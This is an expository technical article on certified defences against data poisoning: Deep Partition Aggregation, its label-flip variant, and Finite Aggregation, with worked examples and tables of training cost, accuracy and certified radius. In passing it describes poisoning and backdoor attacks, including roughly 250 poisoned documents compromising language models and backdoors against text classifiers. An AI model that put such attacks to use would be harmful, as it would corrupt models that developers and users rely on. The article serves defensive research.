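# The computational cost of certified defences against data poisoning

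## Why guarantees against poisoning require many models

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds, alters or deletes training examples rather than changing the finished model, and ordinary training then builds the fault into the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies these attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks lower the model's overall performance, so routine accuracy checks usually expose them. Targeted attacks change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data so that the model gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when the trigger appears in a test input. The simplest method is the label flip, which changes the label of one training example but not its content.

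Poisoning has happened in the real world, although NIST considers it difficult to mount there because the attacker needs some control over training. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day, and attackers have sent millions of emails to try to spoil Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from the messages they received.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If this holds generally, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Most guarantees against poisoning are stated in terms of that number.

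Many defences look for suspicious examples or try to repair the model afterwards. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods typically assume something about what clean data or the attack looks like, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. A certified defence instead offers a proof of its guarantee against poisoning.

### What a certificate promises

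Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, define a certificate as a lower bound on the amount of poisoning needed to change the model's answer on a particular test input. The certified radius is the largest amount of poisoning for which the defence guarantees that this answer will not change. If a photograph has a certified radius of 12, no set of 12 inserted training examples can change its classification. The classification may withstand more poisoning than the certificate guarantees. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, call a certificate exact when these two amounts are equal.

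The defender does not need a clean dataset to start from, because the guarantee covers every dataset within the radius of the one used. If that dataset contains no more poison than the radius allows, the answer is the same as clean data would have produced. The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger cannot fool a model trained on clean data (Wang and Feizi, 2023, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*).

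A model can be guaranteed to keep giving the wrong answer for an input, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly at a given amount of poisoning. They often summarise this as median certified robustness, the amount of poisoning at which half the test inputs are still certified, though papers differ on which inputs they count. Levine and Feizi count all test inputs, including those the model gets wrong, and let the attacker poison the training set differently for each input, up to the full amount each time.

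### Why not certify a single model?

In principle, a guarantee can be computed for a single model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, which gives an exact guarantee for an ordinary, unmodified model. The paper does this for small linear models. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard in general, so with every known method the work grows extremely fast with problem size in the worst case, and a neural network with many training steps produces a very large problem.

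One approach uses less computation but gives up exactness. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes, step by step, a region that contains every set of model parameters the attacker could produce. The resulting guarantees are never false, but each step overestimates the region a little, and it can grow until it rules nothing out.

Voting defences train many models on different parts or random samples of the data and reason about the majority vote, so they don't need to analyse training itself. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call this the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. The need for many models is practical, because other certificates exist but mostly apply only to particular learning algorithms or give loose bounds.

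### Splitting the data and counting the votes

Levine and Feizi's method is the simplest version. The defender divides the training data into k non-overlapping groups, trains one model (a base classifier) on each, and returns the class that gets the most votes. An example inserted by the attacker lands in one group, so it can change only one of the k base classifiers.

For a poisoned example to affect only one classifier, its group must depend on the example alone. If the defender assigned examples to groups in order, inserting one at the start would push every later example into the next group, and a single poisoned example would affect all k classifiers. Levine and Feizi instead compute a number from each example (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and use the remainder after division by k to choose its group. They also sort each group before training and fix the random seeds, so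 that the same group always yields the same classifier.

How much harm can one example do to the classifier that sees it? A black-box certificate assumes the worst: one poisoned example can turn that classifier's vote to any class the attacker likes. This is pessimistic, but it means the proof needs no knowledge of how the classifier works. If the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner loses one and the runner-up gains one. One poisoned example therefore narrows the gap by at most two, as Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, put it, and this is where the division by two comes from:

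certified radius = floor((votes for the winner − largest adjusted rival count) / 2)

"Floor" means rounding down. A rival's adjusted count is its number of votes, plus one if it would beat the winner in a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered class.

Take seven voters and three classes: cat (0), dog (1) and horse (2).

| Votes | Winner | Calculation | Certified radius |
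|---|---|---|---|
| 7 dog | dog | (7 − (0 + 1)) / 2 = 3 | 3 |
| 5 dog, 2 cat | dog | (5 − (2 + 1)) / 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 dog, 2 cat, 1 horse | dog | (4 − (2 + 1)) / 2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 cat, 2 dog, 1 horse | cat | (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 | 1 |

If five models vote for dog and two for cat, one poisoned example can make the count 4–3 by switching one vote from dog to cat, and dog still wins. A second can make it 3–4, and cat wins. If the votes are four for dog, two for cat and one for horse, a single poisoned example can produce a 3–3 tie between dog and cat. The tie-breaking rule favours cat, so nothing is certified. If cat had the four votes and dog the two, the same tie would go to cat, the original winner, and the certified radius would be one.

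When k models vote on a prediction, the winning class gets at most k votes and a rival gets at least zero, so the gap between them is at most k. The certified radius, which is the number of poisoned examples the guarantee covers, is therefore at most floor(k/2). Seven models can never certify more than three poisoned examples, even when they all agree. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that k should be as large as the data allow.

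To certify a prediction against r poisoned examples under any tie-breaking rule, the winner must lead by at least 2r + 1 votes, so there must be at least 2r + 1 groups. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses this margin for language models. With only 2r groups, certification is possible only if the vote is unanimous and the winner also wins ties. Withstanding 250 inserted documents, the number in the language-model experiments, would take at least 501 groups, and 501 would be enough only if every base classifier agreed.

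The base classifiers rarely all agree. Splitting the training data into more groups leaves fewer examples in each, so the base classifiers make more mistakes and their votes are more divided. As the number of groups, k, grows, the largest possible guarantee increases, but the typical vote gap between the top two classes shrinks as a share of k. This limit on the guarantee applies when the defence treats each base classifier as a black box and assumes that one poisoned example can change its vote. If the defender can prove that a base classifier withstands several poisoned examples, the attacker needs more of them to change its vote, and fewer groups may be enough.

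### What counts as one poisoned example

Levine and Feizi measure poisoning by the number of insertions and deletions that separate the clean dataset from the poisoned one. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting the changed version, and the two versions may belong to different groups. The seven unanimous voters above, with their radius of three, are therefore safe against three inserted examples but only one altered example.

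A label flip also counts as two changes under this rule. However, if the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign examples to groups by their content, which the attacker can't alter. Each flip then affects only one group and counts as one change, so the same votes certify at least twice as many flips. For the seven unanimous voters, the guarantee rises from one flip to three.

Gosch and colleagues show that the argument applies to any objects, provided each object's group does not depend on the value of any other object. In a graph, adding or removing a link counts as one change and modifying a link counts as two. Rose and Oprea, however, consider an attacker who only replaces examples, and they count each replacement once, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with Levine and Feizi's.

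### The cost accounts

A certified defence may take a lot of computation to train, keep people waiting, multiply the work of every prediction, fill storage, or need heavy computation to produce the certificate. A defence can do badly on one of these measures and well on another.

Total training compute is the processor time of all base classifiers added together, whether or not they run in parallel. Suppose that every base classifier has the same architecture and makes the same number of passes, or epochs, over its own group. Then:

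total training compute = k × start-up cost + epochs × cost per example × (sizes of all groups added together)

The start-up compute is what a training run uses regardless of the amount of data. When the groups are disjoint, their sizes add up to the size of the dataset, so the second term is roughly the compute needed to train one ordinary model. Training a thousand classifiers, each on a thousandth of the data, takes about as much compute as training one classifier on all of it, plus a thousand start-ups.

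This assumes that the number of epochs is fixed. If classifiers trained on small groups need more passes to learn anything useful, the second term grows. It grows k-fold if the defender gives every classifier as many update steps as a full model, with the same batch size.

Training compute also grows k-fold if every base classifier sees all the data, since that takes k full training runs. Levine and Feizi faced this problem when defending against label flips. These attacks leave the content of every example trustworthy, so each base classifier can learn from all of it, but with many training methods the total time would rise in proportion to k. They avoided this by learning features from the unlabelled data once and sharing them among the classifiers. Other methods put each example into several groups but not all k, and their training time rises with the number of groups per example.

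The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images. Here is the arithmetic for the two values of k that Levine and Feizi tried on it:

| | k = 1,200 | k = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average images per disjoint group | 50 | 20 |
| Ceiling on the certified radius | 600 | 1,500 |
| Start-ups | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Images processed per epoch, disjoint groups | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Images processed per epoch, all data to every classifier | 72 million | 180 million |
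| Forward passes per prediction | 1,200 | 3,000 |

With groups this small, start-up takes up most of the time for each classifier. The time Levine and Feizi measured per classifier fell only from 0.33 to 0.27 minutes, although each group shrank by more than half.

Base classifiers can be trained independently, so with enough hardware, training all of them in parallel can take only as long as training the slowest one. This shortens the wall-clock time, or the time from start to finish, but the total training compute stays the same.

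Splitting the data limits the compute needed for training, but not for prediction. All k base classifiers have to process the input, which takes k forward passes however the defender divided the data. With a fixed architecture, inference therefore takes k times as much compute as it would with a single model, as Wang and Feizi note. The defender trains the classifiers once per version of the system but has to run all of them for every query.

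Ghitu and Wicker's experiment with a language model that chooses software tools shows that a defence can be quick to train but take far more computation to use. They split 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each group. They report that such a system can be trained and deployed in under two hours on a single GPU. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to induce a different valid tool call, close to the maximum possible guarantee of 250. But an answer that took the original model 0.3 seconds took 150 seconds when the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel brings the wait back to 0.3 seconds, but it still takes 500 times the computation and requires enough hardware to run all the models at once.

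Storage also grows with k, because the defender must keep every base classifier for as long as the system answers queries. If each classifier is a complete network, the defender must store k sets of weights. Ghitu and Wicker used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights on top of a frozen model, so a defender can store one large model and 500 small additions.

In the simplest case, the certificate takes almost no extra computation, since the votes have already been counted and the formula only subtracts and halves. Methods based on random subsets or random noise must estimate the vote from a sample, and Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on MNIST to do this. A white-box certificate, which also uses how much poisoning each base classifier can withstand, shifts computation from training to proving the guarantee. Mohgaonkar and colleagues start from a search whose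 worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of groups and classes, and they had to reformulate it to run in polynomial time. Certification within each group was also hard to scale, because the earlier exact method they built on, for label flips against a single neural network, could handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

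## Deep Partition Aggregation: disjoint groups of training examples

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) divides the training data into disjoint groups and trains a classifier on each. Although this adds no training examples, total training time still rises with the number of groups, k, and on harder datasets the extra classifiers can weaken the guarantee.

### From dataset to vote

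The defender assigns each training example to a group using a hash, which is a number computed from the example. The defender then sorts each group by pixel values and labels, and trains one network on it with the group's number as the random seed. The networks vote on each new image, and a class can win with 30% of the votes if no rival has more.

The hash should have a range much larger than k and spread the examples roughly evenly, but it doesn't have to be secret. The proof already allows for an attacker who knows the hash and designs each poisoned image to fall in a different group. This is a stronger attack than putting them all in the same group, which would corrupt only one vote.

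Each network must use nothing from the other groups, a rule that is easy to break by accident. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs using the average and spread of the pixel values in the training set. The published code that Levine and Feizi adapted took these two numbers from the whole dataset, even when training on a small part of it. One inserted image would then slightly alter the inputs of all k networks, and the proof would no longer hold. Levine and Feizi therefore compute the two numbers separately for each group.

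### Why training has to be repeatable

The certificate requires that a group the attacker leaves unchanged produce the same classifier, and therefore the same vote, as before. Ordinary neural-network training does not guarantee this. Two training runs on the same images use different random initial weights, image orders and crops, so the resulting networks may classify a test image differently. A vote could then change in a group with no poison, and the number of poisoned groups would no longer limit the number of changed votes.

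Sorting and seeding remove these differences and take very little time. GPU arithmetic is harder to control, because a GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order of addition. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the guidance for PyTorch, the software used for DPA. With fixed seeds and deterministic settings, training can repeat exactly on one platform and software release, but this is generally not guaranteed across GPU designs or software versions. Even random numbers generated from the same seed can differ between GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared five GPU models and found that they produced identical lists of up to 40,960 random numbers, but an older model produced a different list when the length reached 40,961.

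This matters less for a certificate than for a scientific replication, because the certificate compares the classifiers that one defender would get from two different datasets, and nobody else has to reproduce them. A defender with several kinds of GPU can meet the proof's requirements by always training a given group number on the same kind.

Deterministic settings can also slow training down. *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision* (2024) cites an earlier benchmark that found the slowdown can be significant. In an extreme case, *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully auditable training run for a language model with a billion parameters took about five times as long as it would with optimised PyTorch. But that run had to keep several machines in exact agreement, while each of DPA's small networks can train on a single GPU. Levine and Feizi measured their training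 times with deterministic code, so they already include any slowdown it caused.

Giving each group its own seed also improved accuracy slightly, with no extra computation. With 1,200 groups on MNIST, the ensemble's accuracy was 95.85% with distinct seeds and 95.33% with a shared seed. A shared seed makes the networks' mistakes more alike, perhaps because their images are all cropped in the same way, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the networks make.

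### Training time

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three image collections. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,209 training images of 43 kinds of sign. Every base classifier was a small convolutional network called Network-in-Network. They report the training time per group on a single GPU, and multiplying it by k gives the total:

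| Dataset | k | Images per group | Minutes per group | Total GPU time | Accuracy of a base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 0.33 | 6.6 hours | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 0.27 | 13.5 hours | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.49 | 1.2 hours | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 0.58 | 2.4 hours | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
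| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.30 | 5.0 hours | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 2.64 | 2.2 hours | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 1.60 | 2.7 hours | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The last column counts inserted or deleted images, with the median taken over all test images.

On CIFAR-10, total training time rises from about 75 minutes with 50 groups to 145 with 250 and 300 with 1,000, although one epoch across all groups always covers the same 50,000 images. The increase comes from the start-up time of the extra training runs.

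The MNIST figures give a rough estimate of this start-up time. Cutting the average group from 50 images to 20 saved 0.06 minutes per group, or 0.002 minutes per image. At that rate, 50 images take 0.10 of the 0.33 minutes, and the remaining 0.23 minutes, about 14 seconds, is start-up. Across the whole ensemble, processing the images takes 120 minutes with either number of groups, while start-up takes 276 minutes with 1,200 groups and 690 minutes with 3,000.

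The CIFAR-10 times for 50 and 1,000 groups imply almost the same start-up time, 0.24 minutes. If the same straight line holds for one group of 50,000 images, a single undefended network would take about an hour to train. With 50 groups, DPA would then need about 20% more GPU time than ordinary training, and with 1,000 groups it would need nearly five times as much. These estimates are approximate, since the line predicts 0.49 minutes per group for 250 groups and the measured time was 0.58. The start-up time could also be very different on other software or hardware.

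With 50 GPUs working in parallel, a defender could train the 50-group CIFAR-10 ensemble in about a minute and a half.

Dividing the data does not always keep total training time down. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, applied DPA to BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of about 60,000 pieces of text. Fine-tuning one model took 1.5 hours, while DPA took 8.3 hours with 5 groups, 11.5 with 10 and 13.2 with 20. DPA with 5 groups took longer than fine-tuning five models on all the data, which would have taken 7.5 hours. The times are approximate averages from experiments on three types of GPU, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

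A defender can also set the total amount of training in advance. In an experiment on training language models from human preferences, Ghitu and Wicker trained a single model for 5,000 steps and each of 20 base models for 250, so that both setups used 5,000 steps in total.

### What more groups buy

On MNIST, increasing the number of groups from 1,200 to 3,000 doubled the training time. Median certified robustness rose by 14%, from 448 images to 509, but accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of groups from 50 to 1,000 quadrupled the computation. Median certified robustness fell from 9 images to 5 and then to none as the number of groups grew, and accuracy fell from 70.16% to 44.52%.

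The entry for the largest CIFAR-10 ensemble is "None" because it misclassifies more than half of the test images, so it cannot certify half of them even without poison. It can still certify some images at large radii. The radius cannot exceed k/2, so a 50-group ensemble can certify against at most 25 insertions. A larger ensemble can therefore do better against heavy poisoning, though only for a minority of images.

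A network can learn more from a small group of MNIST digits than from a small group of CIFAR-10 photographs. With 1,200 groups on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, each group has 50 images on average. A base classifier trained on one group recognises 77% of digits but only 23% of photographs, compared with 10% for random guessing. Voting raises these figures to 96% and 45%, but many of the CIFAR-10 votes are close, so a few poisoned images can overturn them.

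Suppose a learning method needs about n examples to classify reliably. A dataset of N examples then provides about N/n useful groups, and the certified radius can be at most about half that number. Once the groups have shrunk to n examples, splitting them further helps little, and a larger guarantee requires a method that learns from fewer examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) formalises this idea by conjecturing an upper limit on the poisoning that any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner possible comes within a constant factor of that limit.

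On the traffic signs, Levine and Feizi improved the results with histogram equalisation, a standard adjustment that takes little computation and reduces differences in lighting between images. With 50 groups, it raised the accuracy of the base classifiers from 74% to 81% and the median certified robustness from 20 to 23. Doubling the number of groups without this adjustment cut the median from 20 to 4.

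More groups can also help against attacks too large for the certificate to cover. Gupta and Krishna tested a backdoor attack on sentiment classification. The attack succeeded every time against an undefended model, 76% of the time against DPA with 5 groups, and 17% of the time with 100. Accuracy fell from 95% without a defence to 94% with 5 groups and 88% with 100.

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, used only 15 groups for CIFAR-10 because this kept accuracy above 80% with their network. With 15 groups, DPA can certify a prediction against at most seven insertions, but the attacks in their experiments poisoned between 5% and 40% of the training data, or thousands of images. The guarantee does not extend that far, so they were relying on DPA's practical resistance to poisoning.

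### Label flips: learning the features once

Much of DPA's difficulty with CIFAR-10 arises because each base classifier must learn what photographs look like from a few hundred images or fewer. When the attacker can only flip labels, each base classifier can instead use all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own group. Levine and Feizi call this version Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), after semi-supervised learning, which combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones.

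Ordinary semi-supervised learning would take a lot of computation here. Many of the most effective methods use labelled and unlabelled examples together throughout training, so every base classifier would have to process the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers would together process 50 million images per epoch instead of 50,000.

They avoided this by choosing methods that finish with the unlabelled images before using any labels. These methods first train a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content. For MNIST they used RotNet, which learns by predicting how far each image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB they used SimCLR, which learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. The defender trains the extractor once, and all the base classifiers share it. Each classifier is then only a small "head"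 that turns features into a class, trained on the labels in one group. With SimCLR, the head is linear, so it scores each class with a weighted sum of the features.

The extractor never uses labels, so flipping a label cannot affect it and can change only one head. The same design would be unsafe if the attacker could insert images, because one poisoned image could alter the extractor and therefore all k votes.

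SS-DPA can also make its groups equal in size. The defender sorts all the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the k groups in turn. Ordinary DPA can't do this, because its attacker can insert images. Equal groups are better because extra examples bring diminishing returns, so classifiers trained on small groups lose more accuracy than those trained on large groups gain. On MNIST with 3,000 groups, the median was 645 label flips with this method and 606 with hashing.

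| Dataset | k | Minutes per head | Total for all heads | Accuracy of a base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified label flips | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 0.15 | 3.0 hours | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 0.16 | 8.0 hours | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.8 hours | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.43 | 1.8 hours | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 125 |
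| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 5.5 hours | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 500 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 0.78 | 5.2 hours | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 | 200 |

With good features, a large ensemble is worthwhile on CIFAR-10. Going from 50 groups to 1,000 reduces accuracy by less than two percentage points and raises the median certificate from 25 label flips to 392, compared with 175 for the best earlier method. The smaller ensembles already reach or nearly reach the highest guarantee their number of votes allows, so only more groups could raise it under a black-box certificate.

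Ordinary DPA with 50 groups had a median guarantee of nine insertions or deletions. A label flip counts as two of these changes, so the guarantee covers only four flips, compared with 25 for SS-DPA with the same number of groups.

The training times in the table leave out the extractor, which probably takes more computation to train than all the heads together. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained it for 1,000 epochs on all 50,000 images. They trained the heads for 100 epochs on groups that add up to 50,000 images, so the extractor processed at least ten times as many images as all the heads combined. The computation for the extractor does not depend on k, and other people can reuse the trained extractor. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the same pretrained extractors in their 2026 work on white-box certificates and trained only new classifiers on top.

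### Prediction with shared features

Sharing the extractor saves even more computation at prediction time, because SS-DPA runs it once per input and passes its output to k heads instead of running k complete networks.

The CIFAR-10 extractor is a ResNet-18, a common image network. In its usual form for images of this size, it uses roughly 560 million multiplications per image and produces 512 features. A linear head that scores ten classes uses 512 × 10 = 5,120 multiplications, so a thousand heads use about 5 million. The whole vote takes about 1% more computation than a single ResNet-18, while a thousand separate ResNet-18s would take a thousand times as much as one. Storage also falls, from 11 billion weights for a thousand complete networks to about 16 million, with about 11 million in the extractor and 5 million in the heads. The reduction on MNIST is probably smaller, because each head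 there consists of the network's final classification layers and not just a weighted sum.

In one special case, telling handwritten 1s from 7s with a single labelled image in each group, Levine and Feizi obtained 13,007 votes with almost no computation. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters by similarity. Each base classifier gives a test image the label of its one training image if both belong to the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The defender can count the votes in advance, so a prediction only requires measuring the distance from the test image to the centre of each cluster. Because the clusters closely match the two digits, this classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

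### Pretrained features when the attacker can insert examples

Features learned from a separate, trusted dataset allow the same saving against attackers who insert examples. The guarantee then covers only the new training data, and the defender must assume that the pretraining data are not poisoned.

Ghitu and Wicker tried a partial version with their 500 language models for choosing software tools. They froze the first 13 of the model's 16 layers and trained only the last three on each group. The frozen layers are the same in every model, so they run only once per input. This reduces the number of layers to run from 500 × 16 = 8,000 to 13 + 500 × 3 = 1,513, a factor of 5.3. The measured speed-up was up to 5.9, which would cut the wait for an answer from 150 seconds to about 25. The saving is far smaller than with linear heads because each model still needs three layers of its own. The share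 of correct tool choices also fell from 67% to 54%, compared with 40% for the original model without fine-tuning, and the median certified radius fell from 249 to 163.

Even with good features, DPA is limited when there are few training examples to split. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that learn a new task from a handful of examples, using features from pretrained models such as CLIP, which links images with text. A typical task has five classes with ten images each. For every group to contain all five classes, DPA can use at most ten groups, which limits the certified radius to five. Instead of using an ensemble, the paper's method compares the test image with the examples of each class, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest, which limits the effect of a few poisoned examples.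 The method was more accurate than DPA both with and without poisoning, and it certified five test images in less than 0.9 seconds.

Gupta and Krishna's Soft-DPA also reduces the computation needed for prediction, by replacing the ensemble with a single model. It trains k base classifiers as usual, has them all label the whole training set, and then trains a new model to reproduce each label's share of the vote. This adds a training run but divides both prediction time and memory by k. With 100 groups on the sentiment task, the backdoor attack succeeded 13.6% of the time against the new model and 16.8% of the time against the full ensemble, and the new model was slightly more accurate. However, DPA's certificate does not apply to the new model, because it learns from the entire training set, including any poisoned text, and the influence of a single poisoned example is no longer limited to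 one vote.

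## Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election: more models or better voting

The certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) depends only on the vote gap between the top class and the runner-up. It treats every poisoned example as equally harmful and ignores votes for other classes. Two later defences use some of the information that DPA discards. Finite Aggregation trains many more base classifiers on overlapping groups of training data, which multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction. Run-Off Election keeps DPA's classifiers but changes how they vote, which adds almost no computation.

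### Overlapping groups

Finite Aggregation, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a second setting, d, to DPA's k. Each example goes into d groups instead of one. There are kd groups instead of k, so each group still contains about 1/k of the training data. With d = 1, the method is the same as DPA.

The defender hashes the training examples into kd small buckets and sends each bucket to d groups. To choose the groups, the defender draws d different offsets once, using a fixed random seed, and adds each one to the bucket's number. With k = 3 and d = 3, there are nine buckets and nine groups, numbered from 0 to 8. If the offsets are 0, 2 and 5, bucket 4 goes to groups 4, 6 and 0, because the numbering starts again after 8. Every group receives three of the nine buckets, or about a third of the data.

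On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 buckets of about 31 images. Each group combines 32 buckets, so each network still learns from about 1,000 images, as it would in DPA with 50 groups. But the defender trains 1,600 networks instead of 50. Together they process 1.6 million images per epoch instead of 50,000, with 32 times as many start-ups, so both parts of the total training compute grow d-fold. Storage and inference compute also grow d-fold, since every prediction takes kd forward passes.

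The largest ensemble that Wang and colleagues tested, on MNIST with k = 1,200 and d = 32, has 38,400 networks. Levine and Feizi measured a training time of 0.33 minutes per network for groups of this size. At that rate, training the ensemble would take about 211 GPU hours, compared with 6.6 for DPA.

### Why overlap can enlarge the guarantee

With the simplest certificate, overlap gains nothing, because there are d times as many votes but one poisoned example can corrupt d classifiers, and the two effects cancel out. Gosch and colleagues use such a certificate for graphs, where one change can affect several groups. They multiply the number of changes by the number of groups each can affect.

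Wang and colleagues get a larger guarantee by looking at which d classifiers each bucket reaches and how they voted. Suppose the attacker wants a particular rival to win. Turning a classifier to the rival reduces the winner's lead by two votes if that classifier had voted for the winner, by one if it had voted for a third class, and by nothing if it had already voted for the rival. The most damage that poison in one bucket can do is therefore:

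damage = d + votes for the winner − votes for the rival

These votes come only from the d classifiers that use the bucket, so the damage reaches its maximum of 2d only if all of them voted for the winner. To certify a prediction against r poisoned examples, the defender adds up the damage from the r worst buckets and checks that the winner's lead is at least that large, or at least one vote larger if the rival wins ties. The defender repeats this for every rival.

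Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a small example. Six DPA classifiers cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can move a vote from cat to dog and create a 2–2 tie. Finite Aggregation with d = 2 has twelve classifiers, which cast six votes for cat and two for each of the other classes. Here, no two classifiers that voted for cat share a bucket. One poisoned example can therefore take at most one vote from cat and add at most two to dog, so cat still wins 5–4.

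The gain disappears when the classifiers agree. If all kd vote for the same class, its lead is kd and each poisoned example can reduce that lead by up to 2d, so the certified radius is at most k/2, as in DPA. Overlap can bring a prediction's certified radius closer to this limit but cannot raise the limit.

A small d also helps little, because the certificate depends on the worst buckets rather than the average one. Suppose that 56% of the classifiers vote for the winner, with their votes spread at random. With k = 50 and d = 5, about 14 of the 250 buckets would reach five classifiers that all voted for the winner. An attacker could put one of the first 14 poisoned examples in each of these buckets, and each example could turn all five classifiers against the winner. With d = 32, there would almost certainly be no bucket whose classifiers all voted for the winner.

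The sum of the damages can also be too pessimistic. If two buckets share a classifier, the calculation counts that classifier twice, although its vote can change only once. The guarantee remains valid but may be smaller than necessary. Removing this slack can take a lot of computation. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) studies a related defence that gives each classifier different pixels instead of different training images, and shows that finding the best possible guarantee is NP-hard in general when the sets of pixels overlap. In the paper's experiments, overlapping sets did slightly better than random disjoint sets but often did worse than disjoint sets that spread each classifier's pixels evenly across the image.

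### What the extra classifiers achieve

These are Wang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with k = 50. The third column gives the share of test images whose certified radius grows when the defender replaces the simple vote-gap certificate with the new one and keeps the same classifiers.

| d | Base classifiers | Images with a larger radius | Certified accuracy, 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
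|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPA) | 50 | – | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| 5 | 250 | 1.49% | 59.01% | 46.62% | 19.63% |
| 8 | 400 | 6.67% | 59.80% | 47.40% | 19.72% |
| 16 | 800 | 22.68% | 60.55% | 48.85% | 19.90% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 37.92% | 61.31% | 50.31% | 19.93% |

With 32 times the computation, certified accuracy rises by 3.9 percentage points at 10 changes but by only 0.6 at 20, where a change is one inserted or deleted image. This is consistent with how the certificate works, because a prediction that can withstand 20 changes with k = 50 needs a nearly unanimous vote, and then a change to almost any bucket can do nearly the maximum damage.

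The largest gains on the other datasets are similar. On MNIST with k = 1,200, certified accuracy at 300 changes rises from 77.12% to 80.17%, and on the GTSRB traffic signs with k = 100 it rises from 30.19% to 34.96% at 15 changes. Some of the smaller ensembles do slightly worse than DPA, which Wang and colleagues attribute to comparing different sets of trained networks.

Raising d hardly changes accuracy without poison, because each network still learns from the same amount of data. This is its main advantage over raising k. Against heavier poisoning, however, raising k can certify far more images with less computation. At 20 changes, DPA with 250 groups certifies 34.01% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 19.93% for the 1,600 classifiers in the last row of the table. At Levine and Feizi's measured speeds, the 250 networks would take about 2.4 GPU hours to train and the 1,600 about 40. At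 10 changes, the 1,600 classifiers certify more images than the 250, 50.31% compared with 44.31%, and they also classify far more images correctly without poison.

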